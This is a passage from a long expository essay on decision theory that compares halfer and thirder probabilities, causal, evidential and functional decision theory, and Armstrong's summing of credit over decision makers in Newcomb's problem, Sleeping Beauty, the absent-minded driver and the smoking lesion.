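The thirder's $166.67 is the gain per decision maker. There are 1.5 decision makers on average, so the total expected gain is 1.5 × $166.67 = $250. Dividing by 1.5 doesn't change which choice is better, because one-boxing and two-boxing lead to the same number of simulations.

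The halfer takes both boxes and earns $250 less per run, on average, than a one-boxer. Over 1,000 runs, there are 1,000 real decisions and 500 simulated ones, a ratio of two to one. The halfer uses a ratio of three to one, which gives the simulated decision too little weight.

More generally, let *s* be the probability that Omega simulates you and *X* the prize. One-boxing is the better policy when *sX* is more than $1,000, and a causal thirder one-boxes under the same condition. A causal halfer one-boxes only when *sX* is more than (2 − *s*) × $1,000. If *s* is 1/2, one-boxing is the better policy for any prize above $2,000, but the causal halfer one-boxes only if the prize is above $3,000. If Omega always simulates you, *s* is 1 and the two conditions are the same.

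### Matching the probabilities to the decision theory

Halfing gives the right answer if you combine it with evidential decision theory. An evidential reasoner assumes that the real and simulated participants choose alike. On heads, one-boxing costs $1,000. On tails, it gains $2,500 − $1,000 = $1,500. A halfer gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2, so the expected gain is $250. A thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and gets an expected gain of $666.67.

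| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoner | One-boxes if the prize is above $2,000 | One-boxes if the prize is above $3,000 |
| Evidential reasoner | One-boxes if the prize is above $1,500 | One-boxes if the prize is above $2,000 |

Of the four combinations, only the causal thirder and the evidential halfer have the correct threshold. A causal halfer gives the simulated decision too little weight. An evidential thirder double-counts the decision makers, first by giving tails extra weight because there are two of them, and again by counting what both of them do. With a prize of $1,750, an evidential thirder would one-box and lose $125 per run on average.

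Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) describe the same two pairings in general terms in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. The ex ante best policy is always stable for a causal thirder, who imagines changing one decision, and for an evidential halfer, who imagines changing every decision made with the same information. In their version of halfing, Sleeping Beauty still assigns heads a probability of 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday.

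The driver's problem supports these pairings. Halfing keeps the original probabilities of how the trip will go. Every trip reaches at least one junction, so an evidential halfer who arrives at one still values his policy at 4*p* − 3*p*² and prefers 2/3. Schwarz concludes that the paradox is a reason to be a halfer. But a causal thirder can stick to 2/3 as well, so the driver's problem alone can't settle whether to be a halfer. Halfing also has the awkward consequence that a driver who learns he is at the first junction must think that a coin with a 2/3 chance of telling him to continue will do so only half the time.

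A causal halfer can't stick to the best policy, which is to continue with probability 2/3. If he expects to follow it, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first junction. Exiting is then worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he prefers to continue. The only policy he could settle on is to continue about 74% of the time. Piccione and Rubinstein noted that their result fails for such beliefs, though in this case the mistake lowers the trip's value by less than 0.02.

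They also showed how someone could exploit a halfer. Suppose a fair coin determines whether you face one decision or two, and at each decision somebody offers you a bet that pays $1.10 if it is the only decision and costs $1 otherwise. As a halfer, you give each case probability 1/2, so the bet seems to be worth 5 cents and you accept. But if there are two decisions, you lose $1 twice, so accepting costs you 45 cents per run on average.

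The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock designed a pair of bets that turns this into a certain loss. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty accepts a bet that loses slightly less than $15 on heads and wins slightly more than $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered another bet, which wins slightly more than $10 on heads and loses slightly less than $10 on tails. A halfer who considers only the bet in front of her accepts every time. On heads she loses about $15 and wins about $10, and on tails she wins about $15 and loses about $10 twice, so she loses about $5 either way.

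*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* reports Briggs's point that this works only against a halfer who follows causal decision theory. An evidential halfer expects to make the same choice at both wakings on tails, so she values the later bet at about 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5 and refuses it. A causal thirder also refuses it, because she values it at 1/3 × $10 − 2/3 × $10, or about −$3.33. Briggs's own pair of bets, described earlier, works against evidential thirders. These two combinations, causal halfers and evidential thirders, are the same two that the table identifies.

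*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* uses this to defend halfing, and argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for Beauty's problem because it treats her choice on the other day as open. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a generalised Sleeping Beauty problem in which even causal thirders accept bets that are certain to lose. It attributes this to causal decision theory, which lets outcomes that Beauty knows to be impossible affect her choice. This is consistent with Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem, which guarantees that a causal thirder can stick to the best policy but not that she will avoid every worse one.

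Evidential halfers have a similar weakness. Suppose Beauty sees a sheet of coloured paper each time she wakes. On heads, the paper is equally likely to be red or blue. On tails, she sees one colour on Monday and the other on Tuesday, in random order. If she follows the strict rule of eliminating a world only if nobody in it has her evidence, seeing red rules out half of the heads worlds and none of the tails worlds. Her probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and seeing blue would lower it just as much. If she also expects to choose alike whichever colour she sees, she will value bets as an evidential thirder does and lose $5 on Briggs's bets however the coin lands.

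## Does summing over decision makers give the correct answer?

Armstrong's sum equals the ex ante expected utility in the green rooms problem, Newcomb's problem, and the absent-minded driver problem. This holds for every problem of this kind, provided that the credit shares add up to the whole payoff in every outcome.

### The proof

A *history* is one complete course that events can take. The driver's problem has three histories, in which he exits at the first junction, exits at the second, or passes both. Let *P*(*h*) be the probability of history *h* when every correlated decision follows the policy being evaluated, and let *U*(*h*) be the payoff. Cooper and colleagues define ex ante expected utility as the sum of *P*(*h*)*U*(*h*) over all histories.

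Now divide the payoff of each history among the decision makers who exist in it. Let *w<sub>i</sub>*(*h*) be the fraction that goes to decision maker *i*, which is zero if *i* doesn't exist in *h*. Assume that these fractions add up to 1 in every history. Then:

1. The existence probability *e<sub>i</sub>* is the total probability of the histories that contain *i*.
2. The credit share *c<sub>i</sub>* is the average of *w<sub>i</sub>*(*h*) × *U*(*h*) over those histories. To calculate it, add up *P*(*h*) × *w<sub>i</sub>*(*h*) × *U*(*h*) and divide by *e<sub>i</sub>*.
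3. Multiplying *c<sub>i</sub>* by *e<sub>i</sub>* removes the division, so decision maker *i* contributes the sum of *P*(*h*) × *w<sub>i</sub>*(*h*) × *U*(*h*) over all histories.
4. Add the contributions of all the decision makers and group them by history. Each history now appears as *P*(*h*) × *U*(*h*) times the sum of its fractions, and that sum is 1. The total is therefore *P*(*h*) × *U*(*h*) added up over all histories, which is the ex ante expected utility.

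For the driver who continues two-thirds of the time, the numbers are:

| | Probability × payoff | Contribution of the driver at the first junction | Contribution of the driver at the second junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first junction | 1/3 × 0 = 0 | 0 | none |
| Exits at the second junction | 2/9 × 4 = 8/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Passes both | 4/9 × 1 = 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Total | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

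Armstrong adds up the columns for the two drivers, while the ordinary calculation adds up the rows. Both give the same total, just as a shop's total sales are the same whether it adds them by salesperson or by day.

The credit share must be averaged over only the histories in which the decision maker exists. For the driver at the second junction, that average is 1, and his contribution is 1 times 2/3, the probability that he exists. Averaging over all trips would give a credit share of 2/3. Multiplying this by 2/3 would count that probability twice and value the trip at 10/9 instead of 4/3.

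The proof doesn't assume that the decisions match. If people randomise, or if Omega sometimes makes mistakes, only the probabilities of the histories change. The proof also doesn't require the expected number of decision makers to be finite. Suppose a machine tosses a coin until it lands heads, then makes 2 copies of you if that took one toss, 4 if it took two, 8 if it took three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of copies, so that number is infinite. Thirding has to divide by it, and Armstrong notes that thirding fails whenever the expected number is infinite. But if the copies jointly earn £1 by accepting some offer, their shares add up to £1 however many copies there are, so summing over decision makers gives £1.

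### Histories in which nobody decides

The sum runs over decision makers, so it leaves out the payoff of any history that contains none. In a modified charity problem, there are no deciders on heads, and the charity gets $300. On tails there are still nine deciders, who can secure $1,000 by saying "yea" or $700 by saying "nay". The sum gives $500 for "yea" and $350 for "nay". The true values are $650 and $500, because half the time the charity gets the $300 that the sum leaves out.

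The omission doesn't affect the choice here, and it never will if every simulation and forecast counts as a decision maker. Nothing in a history without decision makers depends on your policy, so the omitted amount is the same for every option.

Summing over decision makers can lead to the wrong choice if forecasts don't count as decision makers. Suppose Omega predicts perfectly, admits only the people it expects to one-box, and sends everyone else a cheque for $2,000,000. A policy of two-boxing is then worth $2,000,000, although nobody who follows it ever sees the boxes. If you count only the person at the boxes as a decision maker, the sum is $0 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing. You can fix this by counting Omega's forecast as well or by adding the cheque separately.

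Apart from that, it hardly matters who is on the list. You could add a passer-by who has nothing to do with the boxes and credit him with a tenth of every payoff. The total stays the same as long as the other fractions are reduced to add up to nine tenths.

### What do the shares contribute?

Wei Dai complained about this freedom, and worked through his two rival rules on the driver's problem. If the first decision maker gets all the credit, the driver at the first junction contributes 4/3 and the driver at the second contributes nothing. If the last one gets it all, they contribute 0 and 4/3. Armstrong's equal split gives 2/3 and 2/3. By the proof, every such rule must give the same total, so no example could show that one of them is right.

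Armstrong defended equal shares only as the simplest choice. The case for them is stronger when the decision makers are copies who can't tell themselves apart, because any unequal split would rest on a difference that none of them could observe. That argument doesn't apply to an Omega that predicts from records, because the forecast is nothing like the person at the boxes.

Wei Dai's complaint that the weights don't add up to 1 is easier to answer. Armstrong called his total a sum of expected utilities, and the third step of the proof supports him. Each decision maker's contribution is an ordinary expected value over all histories, whose probabilities add up to 1. Histories in which that decision maker doesn't exist are given a value of zero.

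Wei Dai also pointed out that the method never uses the probability that the driver is at the first junction. Some people are dissatisfied with updateless decision theory because they feel that a driver who reaches a junction should have such a probability and act on it. Wei Dai said that Armstrong's method does no better at satisfying them. Armstrong explained that he had been responding to Yudkowsky, who seemed ready to give up reasoning from one's own position altogether, and that he wanted a form of such reasoning that predicted payoffs correctly. His method does this, but the shares cancel in the last step of the proof, leaving the formula that an updateless reasoner starts from.

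### From shares to anthropic decision theory

Armstrong later reached much the same view. He wrote in a forum post that three weeks of looking for a new theory had led him back to UDT, which already contained one. That theory covers everyone who will decide as you do, whether they are exact copies, simulations, similar-minded people or enemies, and it counts worlds in which you don't exist. Instead of assigning shares, you specify in your utility function how much you care about each copy.

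Armstrong's paper develops this into *anthropic decision theory*, which he presents as a version of UDT for problems about copies and memory loss. He claims only that agents who follow it can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of choice. For identical copies, he derives its recommendations from three principles. The first is that agents can commit themselves in advance, which was enough to settle the green-room problem. The other two cover cases where commitment is impossible or isn't enough.

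Suppose a machine creates one Sleeping Beauty on heads and two on tails, so that no earlier Beauty could have made a commitment. Armstrong's principle of irrelevant outside details implies that these Beauties should choose as the ordinary Beauty would, because how a problem came about doesn't matter if the agents, options, outcomes and probabilities are the same. He imagines giving the ordinary Beauty an extra drug that erases her memories from before Monday, then offering to sell them back to her while she decides. He thinks she shouldn't pay, because nothing in those memories would help her choose.

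Under Armstrong's principle of irrelevant inside details, agents should choose alike in two situations if the same joint decisions are possible in both and give each agent the same utility. Identical copies can't decide differently, so a joint decision in which one accepts and the other refuses isn't possible. Armstrong concedes that causal theorists could object that this builds evidential reasoning into the premises, but he answers that even they would want other people, and their own future copies, to follow the principle.

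For agents who are not identical, the theory relies on *linkings*, which are restrictions on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will both decide the same way". A linking is self-confirming if the agents would make it true by believing it. For example, identical agents who both believe they will decide alike reason from that belief to the same decision. If they both believe they will decide in opposite ways, they still reason identically and decide alike, so that belief is false. An agent who follows the theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility assuming the linkings hold.

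In Newcomb's problem, the link between your choice and a flawless Omega's forecast doesn't depend on what anyone believes, because the two always match. Links between different people's decisions can be harder to settle, because those people may disagree over who should gain most from cooperating. Armstrong leaves open how they should bargain.

### One prize or several?

Armstrong's usual test case is a bet. One copy of Beauty wakes on heads and two wake on tails. Each copy who wakes can pay £*x* for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose the copies all want to raise money for the same cause. On tails they buy two coupons and make 2 × £(1 − *x*), and on heads they buy one and lose £*x*. The expected profit is

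1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so they should pay up to £2/3. Each copy on tails brings in a coupon of her own, so her credit share is the full £(1 − *x*).

If the group instead buys only one coupon, and only if every copy who wakes agrees, the expected profit falls to 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*, and the highest price worth paying is £1/2. On tails, each copy now gets credit for only half of £(1 − *x*). If you still credited each copy with the whole coupon, you would pay up to £2/3, and at a price of 60p the group would lose an average of 10p per run.

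You can also double-count when there really are two coupons. A commenter on the forum described 1,000 people with a common cause, waiting in separate rooms. The organiser offers a coupon to one of them on heads and to two of them on tails. Getting an offer is ordinary evidence for tails and raises its probability to 2/3. The 2/3 already reflects the extra offer on tails, so it would be a mistake to also double the profit because somebody else will make the same purchase. Doing so gives 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x*, which would justify paying up to £4/5, but if everyone paid 75p, the group would lose 12.5p per run on average.

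In Newcomb's problem there is only one payout, however many simulations Omega runs. If you credited both the real participant and a single simulated one with the full amount, you would get $2,000,000 for one-boxing and $2,000 for two-boxing. Both totals are twice the actual payout, so one-boxing still ranks higher. The ranking may change if the number of decision makers depends on chance or on the choice itself.

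Counting the full amount for each person is correct if each of them separately enjoys it. In the original charity problem, the deciders should say "nay", because it is worth $700 and "yea" is worth only $550. Armstrong considers a version in which only the deciders get any satisfaction from the donation, perhaps because nobody else sees photographs of the children it helps. You have a 1/10 chance of being a decider on heads and a 9/10 chance on tails, so beforehand the policies are worth:

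- "yea": 1/2 × 1/10 × $100 + 1/2 × 9/10 × $1,000 = $455
- "nay": 1/2 × 1/10 × $700 + 1/2 × 9/10 × $700 = $350

If this is what you care about, you should say "yea". Your overall chance of being a decider is 1/2, and dividing by it gives $910 and $700. Deciders in the original problem went wrong by using these same figures, because they counted one donation nine times, but in the new version nine people each get something from it.

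### Copies who care only about themselves

So far, the copies have agreed about which histories are better. If each coupon buyer keeps her own winnings and cares about nobody else's, "everything to me" doesn't yet give a value for *U*(*h*), because it doesn't specify how she values a history in which someone exactly like her exists and she does not.

To separate the possibilities, Armstrong gives two otherwise identical copies different names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, the machine creates one or the other with equal probability. On tails, it creates both. He defines two kinds of selfishness. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about one particular being, herself, and is indifferent to what happens if only Snow White exists. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty also ignores Snow White on tails, when both of them exist, but on heads she cares about whichever of them there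 is, because that person has her mind. From Beauty's point of view, buying a coupon for £*x* is worth:

| | Probability | Copies add up their winnings | Copies average their winnings | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
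| Expected value | | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 1/2 − *x* | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |
| Highest price worth paying | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The coin and the ordinary probabilities are the same in every column. A bystander who saw only the prices might think that some of these people were thirders and others halfers.

The averaging column also depends on how many people are included. If Beauty averages over one outsider as well as the copies, the highest price she will pay rises from £1/2 to £4/7. With ten outsiders it is about 65p, and with a very large number it approaches £2/3, because a second copy then barely changes the size of the population and two profits count for almost twice as much as one.

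Armstrong at first thought that selfish copies should pay no more than £1/2. Readers of the forum argued for £2/3, and he concluded that both answers were legitimate. Everyday selfishness developed among people who never had duplicates, and we can extend it to copies in more than one way.

One of those readers raised the problem case of someone who cares only about their own happiness, averaged over all the people they might currently be. Before learning their name, they will pay up to £1/2. Once they learn it, they rule out the heads world in which only the other copy exists, and will pay up to £2/3. This happens whichever name they learn, so they know in advance that they will come to regard their present limit as too low. Armstrong answered that this preference isn't a fixed ranking of histories, because the world they rule out counts before they learn their name but not after. The proof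 needs a *U*(*h*) that stays the same throughout the calculation.

Armstrong also applies the theory to Bostrom's thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher", who knows that the universe is either large or far larger, and that physics favours neither. Suppose there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. A philosopher who uses thirding is nearly certain to be in the larger universe, and will bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence. In Armstrong's view, those odds are reasonable for philosophers who care about one another's winnings, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion of them win. A selfish philosopher would bet only at even odds.

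By Armstrong's own definitions, though, this is true only of psychological selfishness. Suppose the lone philosopher in the smaller universe could equally have been any of those in the larger one. A physically selfish philosopher ignores the cases where the lone philosopher is someone else, so he loses the bet only if he is that philosopher, and he too would accept the long odds.

### What does the simulation want?

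In Newcomb's problem, *U*(*h*) is the money that the real participant takes home. Suppose that the simulated participant wouldn't care about that money if it knew it was a simulation. It then adds nothing to the sum, and you can credit the whole payoff to the real participant. As long as the two decide alike, one-boxing is still worth $1,000,000 to the real participant and two-boxing $1,000.

A causal reasoner's calculation does change. The case for one-boxing was that you might be the simulation and could put $1,000,000 in the box for someone you care about. Let *v* be the value you would place, as the simulation, on each dollar that the real participant gets. If you are equally likely to be either of them, the expected gain from one-boxing is

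1/2 × *v* × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000.

This is positive whenever *v* is above 1/1,000. A causal reasoner therefore takes both boxes only if they care almost nothing about the other participant's money. Someone who valued it at one cent per dollar would gain $4,500 on average by taking one box.

Neal doubts that complete indifference is coherent, because it would extend to your own future self and leave an egoist with nobody to benefit. Armstrong partly agrees, saying that an agent who didn't value even a sufficiently close future version of itself couldn't be said to make decisions at all.

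But an agent can care about its own later stages without caring about a duplicate that exists alongside it. Both of Armstrong's selfish Beauties do this, since on tails neither gives weight to the other copy's winnings. The simulated and real participants both continue the life of the person Omega scanned, so the real one isn't a later stage of the simulated one. Indifference between them therefore seems coherent, even if few people would feel it. A better argument against it is Neal's observation that you never know which participant you are, so you would have to be indifferent to someone who may be you.

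You would also have reason to remove such indifference beforehand. Armstrong thinks selfishness is unstable, because agents who could redefine it would be motivated to do so. Before the scan, you would want any simulation of you to care about your winnings, since its indifference could cost you $1,000,000.

Simulated participants might instead have rewards of their own. The forum post *Omega lies* points out that Omega is wrong when it tells a simulated participant that it has already made its decision. A reader suggested that Omega could more honestly say that either this is a simulation or it has already made its prediction. Another reader objected that this would be a different problem for anyone who valued what they received inside the simulation. Omega might have to run many simulations to predict people who choose at random, so you would probably be in one of them. This reader thought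 a causal reasoner would then be right to take both boxes.

That conclusion needs further assumptions. Suppose Omega runs *k* simulations, everyone decides alike, and you value simulated dollars as much as real ones. The contents of the simulated opaque boxes don't affect the comparison, because participants get them either way. If everyone one-boxes, the group gains $1,000,000 in reality and gives up $1,000 for each of its *k* + 1 members. With a single simulation, one-boxing is still better by $998,000. Two-boxing is better only if there are at least 1,000 simulations, or if each participant cares only about their own reward. In the latter case, two-boxing gets you an extra $1,000 whether you are real or simulated, so it dominates again.

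One reader wanted to rule out such rewards by stipulating that the simulated participant gets no money, and said that even a causal reasoner who cared about their copies would then choose correctly. Another asked why Omega shouldn't hand out simulated dollars, which cost it almost nothing. A third worried that if Omega will switch the simulation off once it has an answer, you might care more about surviving by withholding your answer than about $1,000,000. That is a reason to delay, but it doesn't favour either option, because Omega would switch the simulation off after either answer.

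Omega might also run your way of making decisions with different goals, a possibility raised elsewhere on the forum. Suppose you want as many paperclips as possible in the real world, and the simulated agent wants pleasure in its own future. If you know this, you can tell from your own goals that you are real, and a causal reasoner will then take both boxes. The simulated agent no longer meets the definition of a simulation used so far, because it could work out that it isn't you.

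The sum still applies if the two decisions match, but different goals make a match less likely. Armstrong similarly argues that an altruistic philosopher and a selfish one may follow the same decision theory without their decisions being linked, because they would accept different bets even if both believed they would bet alike.

### Should you maximise this total?

The proof establishes what the sum equals, but not whether you ought to choose the option with the highest total. Two-boxers say you should not choose it when Omega works from records. Cooper and colleagues call their ex ante expected utility an evidential quantity because they calculate it simply by conditioning on your policy.

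Two-boxers can accept that one-boxers win $599,000 more on average when Omega is right 80% of the time. They deny that this difference measures what *you* would gain by leaving the second box behind.

Neal defends this with a story from the philosopher John Pollock, in which Omega bases its forecast on a gene that influences how people choose. After Omega has filled the boxes, you get a rare chance to pay $500 for a test for which variant you have. From either result, you could infer what is probably in the opaque box, and your choice would then be no further evidence about it. Pollock and Neal think that you should take both boxes whatever the result. If so, you may as well take both now and keep the $500. Neal argues that the same holds for any other cause that your choice and the forecast could share, so you should also take both boxes when you don't know what the shared cause is.

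The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects the inference from what you should do when you know what is in the box to what you should do when you don't. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so these are different problems, and it can be rational to take one box before the test and both boxes after it. He says that assuming this change makes no practical difference amounts to assuming that evidential decision theory is wrong.

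Neal replies with a version of the smoking example in which smoking is harmless and the lesion affects how people decide. An evidential reasoner would apparently pay to find out whether they had the lesion, then smoke either way. Neal considers this clearly irrational.

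## Should a prediction made without a simulation count as a copy of you?

Armstrong's sum doesn't depend on which decision maker you are, so it gives the same total whether Omega simulates you or works from records, provided you have already counted the forecast among the correlated decisions. You could have two different reasons for counting it. You might think that you could *be* the forecast, just as you could be a simulation. Or you might be sure that you are the person at the boxes, but think that your choice determines the forecast.

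### Could you be the forecast?

Cooper and colleagues suggest that even if Omega doesn't literally simulate you, perhaps you should still think you might be an entity in its mind. Their reason is that whether you identify with something ought to depend only on how it behaves or functions. If you are certain that the forecast will match your choice, you could treat it as an exact copy of yourself. You would then assign some probability to being the forecast, and a causal reasoner would one-box for the same reason as with a simulation.

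This proposal is tentative, and it depends heavily on the difference between behaving like you and functioning like you. Newcomb's problem calls for one choice between two options, so very simple things can match your behaviour. A slip of paper with "one box" written on it matches a one-boxer perfectly. So does an enemy who wants you to end up poor but always confuses his best option with his worst. You know you are not this enemy, because you know what you want.

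Matching how you function is harder, because the forecast would have to keep matching your choice when the problem changed. For example, if the transparent box held $2,000,000 and you switched to two-boxing, the forecast would have to switch too. A process that matched your choice through every such change would perform much of the same computation as a simulation.

The mathematical model that Cooper and colleagues use leaves out what each copy observes, so it treats an exact copy, which has all your observations, like a "decision-theoretic" copy, which only acts as you do in the relevant situations. This model is enough for working out the best policy, but it doesn't establish that you could be either kind of copy.

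### One computation, two results

The second reason for counting the forecast applies even if you have no doubt about who you are. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that you should treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you take into account everything that depends on that output, including the behavior of anything else that computes the same function.

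Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither causes the other's answer. They say that two systems computing the same function *subjunctively depend* on it. Mere correlation does not imply this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

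FDT's reasoning applies even if Omega predicts your choice from a mental model or notes on scratch paper instead of a simulation, as long as the model or notes accurately represent how you decide. If Omega is right 99% of the time, an FDT reasoner considers only two scenarios: she takes only the opaque box and it is 99% likely to be full, or she takes both boxes and the opaque one is 99% likely to be empty. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes only the opaque box.

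The FDT reasoner affects both the forecast and the physical choice at once, whereas someone who might be a simulation affects only one of them. The difference matters in a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent. Omega puts in the million only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. Suppose it makes this prediction without creating a second deliberator, and you now see two full boxes. You know who you are and what the boxes contain, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking everything. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because people who would take it almost never find the million.

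Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result. They point out that causal and evidential reasoners would also commit to leaving the $1,000 if they had advance notice, and argue that you should be able to act as you would have committed to act. The recommendation is still hard to follow when you can see the million and nothing you do can remove it.

FDT also faces the same logical difficulty as Slepnev's programs. To compare options, you have to ask what would follow if your decision function returned an answer that it can't return. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They are somewhat reassured that mathematicians reason well about a claim before they know whether it is true, and that people can notice when someone is predicting them. But this doesn't settle how closely Omega's notes must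 follow your reasoning before the forecast depends on the same function as your choice.

### An Omega with no deliberator inside

The case against counting a prediction as a copy of you is strongest when Omega has no model of you at all. In one of Neal's examples, Omega sorts people into two categories, A and B. Category A contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. In category B, 55% do.

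If Omega simply forecast the majority choice in each category, it would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both groups, it forecasts one-boxing for everybody in B and for a random 13.9% of the people in A. It is then right about 77% of each group. For 1,000 participants, this works out as follows:

| | Category A | Category B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
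| One-boxers | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Two-boxers | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| Chance that the opaque box is full | 13.9% | 100% | 31.1% |
| Average winnings of one-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | about $770,000 |
| Average winnings of two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | about $231,000 |

One-boxers do far better overall, but within each category two-boxers do better by $1,000. The overall gap exists because most one-boxers are in category B, and taking one box won't put you in that category.

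This Omega's forecast comes from a few percentages and a random draw, and you can't be either of those. The people who supplied the percentages did deliberate, but you know that you are not one of them. A causal reasoner therefore has no reason to think their choice might affect what is in the box, and takes both boxes. Neal thinks this is the right choice.

As before, this is a Newcomb problem only if you don't know too much. The categories might be based on brain volume or a gene variant, so that you have no idea which one you are in. If you also have no other relevant evidence, taking one box is a sign that you are in B, and Neal shows that you should then trust Omega's overall accuracy.

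He argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could build such a predictor today. People may choose differently when they believe the game is real, so Omega would need to show the first participants a fake record of success, watch what they do, and adjust the accuracy it claims until it matches what it can achieve.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something similar in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. There was no such program, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have been right about 70% of the time, both for people who took one box and for people who took two. Neal thinks this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because they chose it using the same 40 people.

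### Does functional decision theory count this forecast?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss an Omega like Neal's, and some of their arguments fail when applied to it. They argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't unfairly punish rational people, because anyone can get the high payout by predictably taking one box. That is false for people in category A, who usually find the box empty even if they have never considered taking two.

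They also have a test for telling a predictor from a mere correlate. A causal reasoner would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before Omega made its prediction, because it would raise her chance of getting the million. She would refuse a commitment never to smoke in a world where smoking is a symptom of cancer risk but doesn't add to it, because the commitment wouldn't lower her risk. If Omega looks only at bowling scores, a commitment to one-box won't change her scores, so by this test Omega is a mere correlate, like the cancer risk.

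Neal thinks FDT has a problem whichever choice it recommends here. If it recommends two-boxing, its followers will be poorer on average than one-boxers, and its supporters can no longer say it succeeds where CDT fails. If it recommends one-boxing, this must be because the choices of earlier participants also depend on your decision function, an idea Neal finds rather extravagant.

When a predictor uses statistics about earlier participants, whether FDT favors one-boxing depends on who those participants were. Suppose Omega predicts that you will do whatever most of 1,000 earlier people in your category did. Of these, 800 chose for reasons unlike yours, with half taking one box and half taking both, and the other 200 reasoned exactly as you are reasoning now. Those 200 decided the majority, so an FDT reasoner has grounds for one-boxing. If 700 of the 1,000 had taken both boxes for other reasons,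 she would have none. FDT therefore gives no single answer for statistical predictors, and you would rarely know enough about the earlier participants to tell which case you were in. A causal reasoner takes both boxes in either case, because all 1,000 people have already chosen.

### Would the same reasoning stop you smoking?

Counting every correlate of your choice as a copy of you leads to bad advice in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion have a 99% chance of cancer, and everyone else has a 1% chance.

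Suppose 90% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of non-smokers do. If you treat the lesion in Armstrong's sum as a decision that matches yours 90% of the time, you get an expected value of $892,000 for abstaining and $109,000 for smoking. You would give up a harmless pleasure to avoid a disease that abstaining can't prevent. You can't detect this mistake from the arithmetic, so you have to know beforehand which things follow from your policy.

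FDT gives better advice. The lesion doesn't involve any evaluation of your decision, so an FDT reasoner assumes her risk of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, and she smokes. Evidential theorists often reach the same conclusion through the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by giving you a craving, you will notice the craving before you decide. The craving is already evidence that you have the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence.

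This defence doesn't help with Neal's version of the lesion, which affects how people decide instead of what they want. Everyone in his version wants to smoke, so your evidence about whether you have the lesion comes from your decision, not from a craving beforehand. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend abstaining, while Neal thinks you should still smoke. On his reading, FDT would also recommend smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on what your decision function returns.

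Ahmed considers this kind of lesion absurd. A lesion that makes people smoke should do so even among people who have never heard of the link with cancer, and their choice can't depend on a dispute between decision theories. Neal answers that we can imagine a world in which everyone has heard of the link. He admits that his story is far-fetched, but it is hardly more so than the original.

Other people's decisions can be misleading correlates too. Neal imagines a liberal voter who is tolerant and conscientious. Tolerance inclines people to be liberal, and conscientiousness inclines them to be conservative. She thinks that other conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the way she does, and most of them support the other side. By evidential reasoning, she should stay at home, because her voting would be a sign of high conservative turnout. Unlike a lesion, these voters deliberate,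 but treating them as copies of her still gives her a strange reason not to vote. An FDT reasoner would first have to ask whether they perform the same computation as she does or only share a character trait with her.

### One forecast for everybody

Neal links the lesion problem to Newcomb's problem with an *impersonal Newcomb problem*, in which Omega makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose the participants are adults in Toronto. You know that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box, and you think the two are equally likely. Omega has learned the correct figure by observing a sample. It fills every opaque box if the figure is 80%, and none if it is 20%.

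If you see yourself as a typical Torontonian, your own choice is evidence about the majority. By Bayes' theorem, after taking one box you should believe that most people would do so, and that the box is full, with probability

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The evidential values are the same as for an ordinary Omega with 80% accuracy, so an evidential reasoner takes one box.

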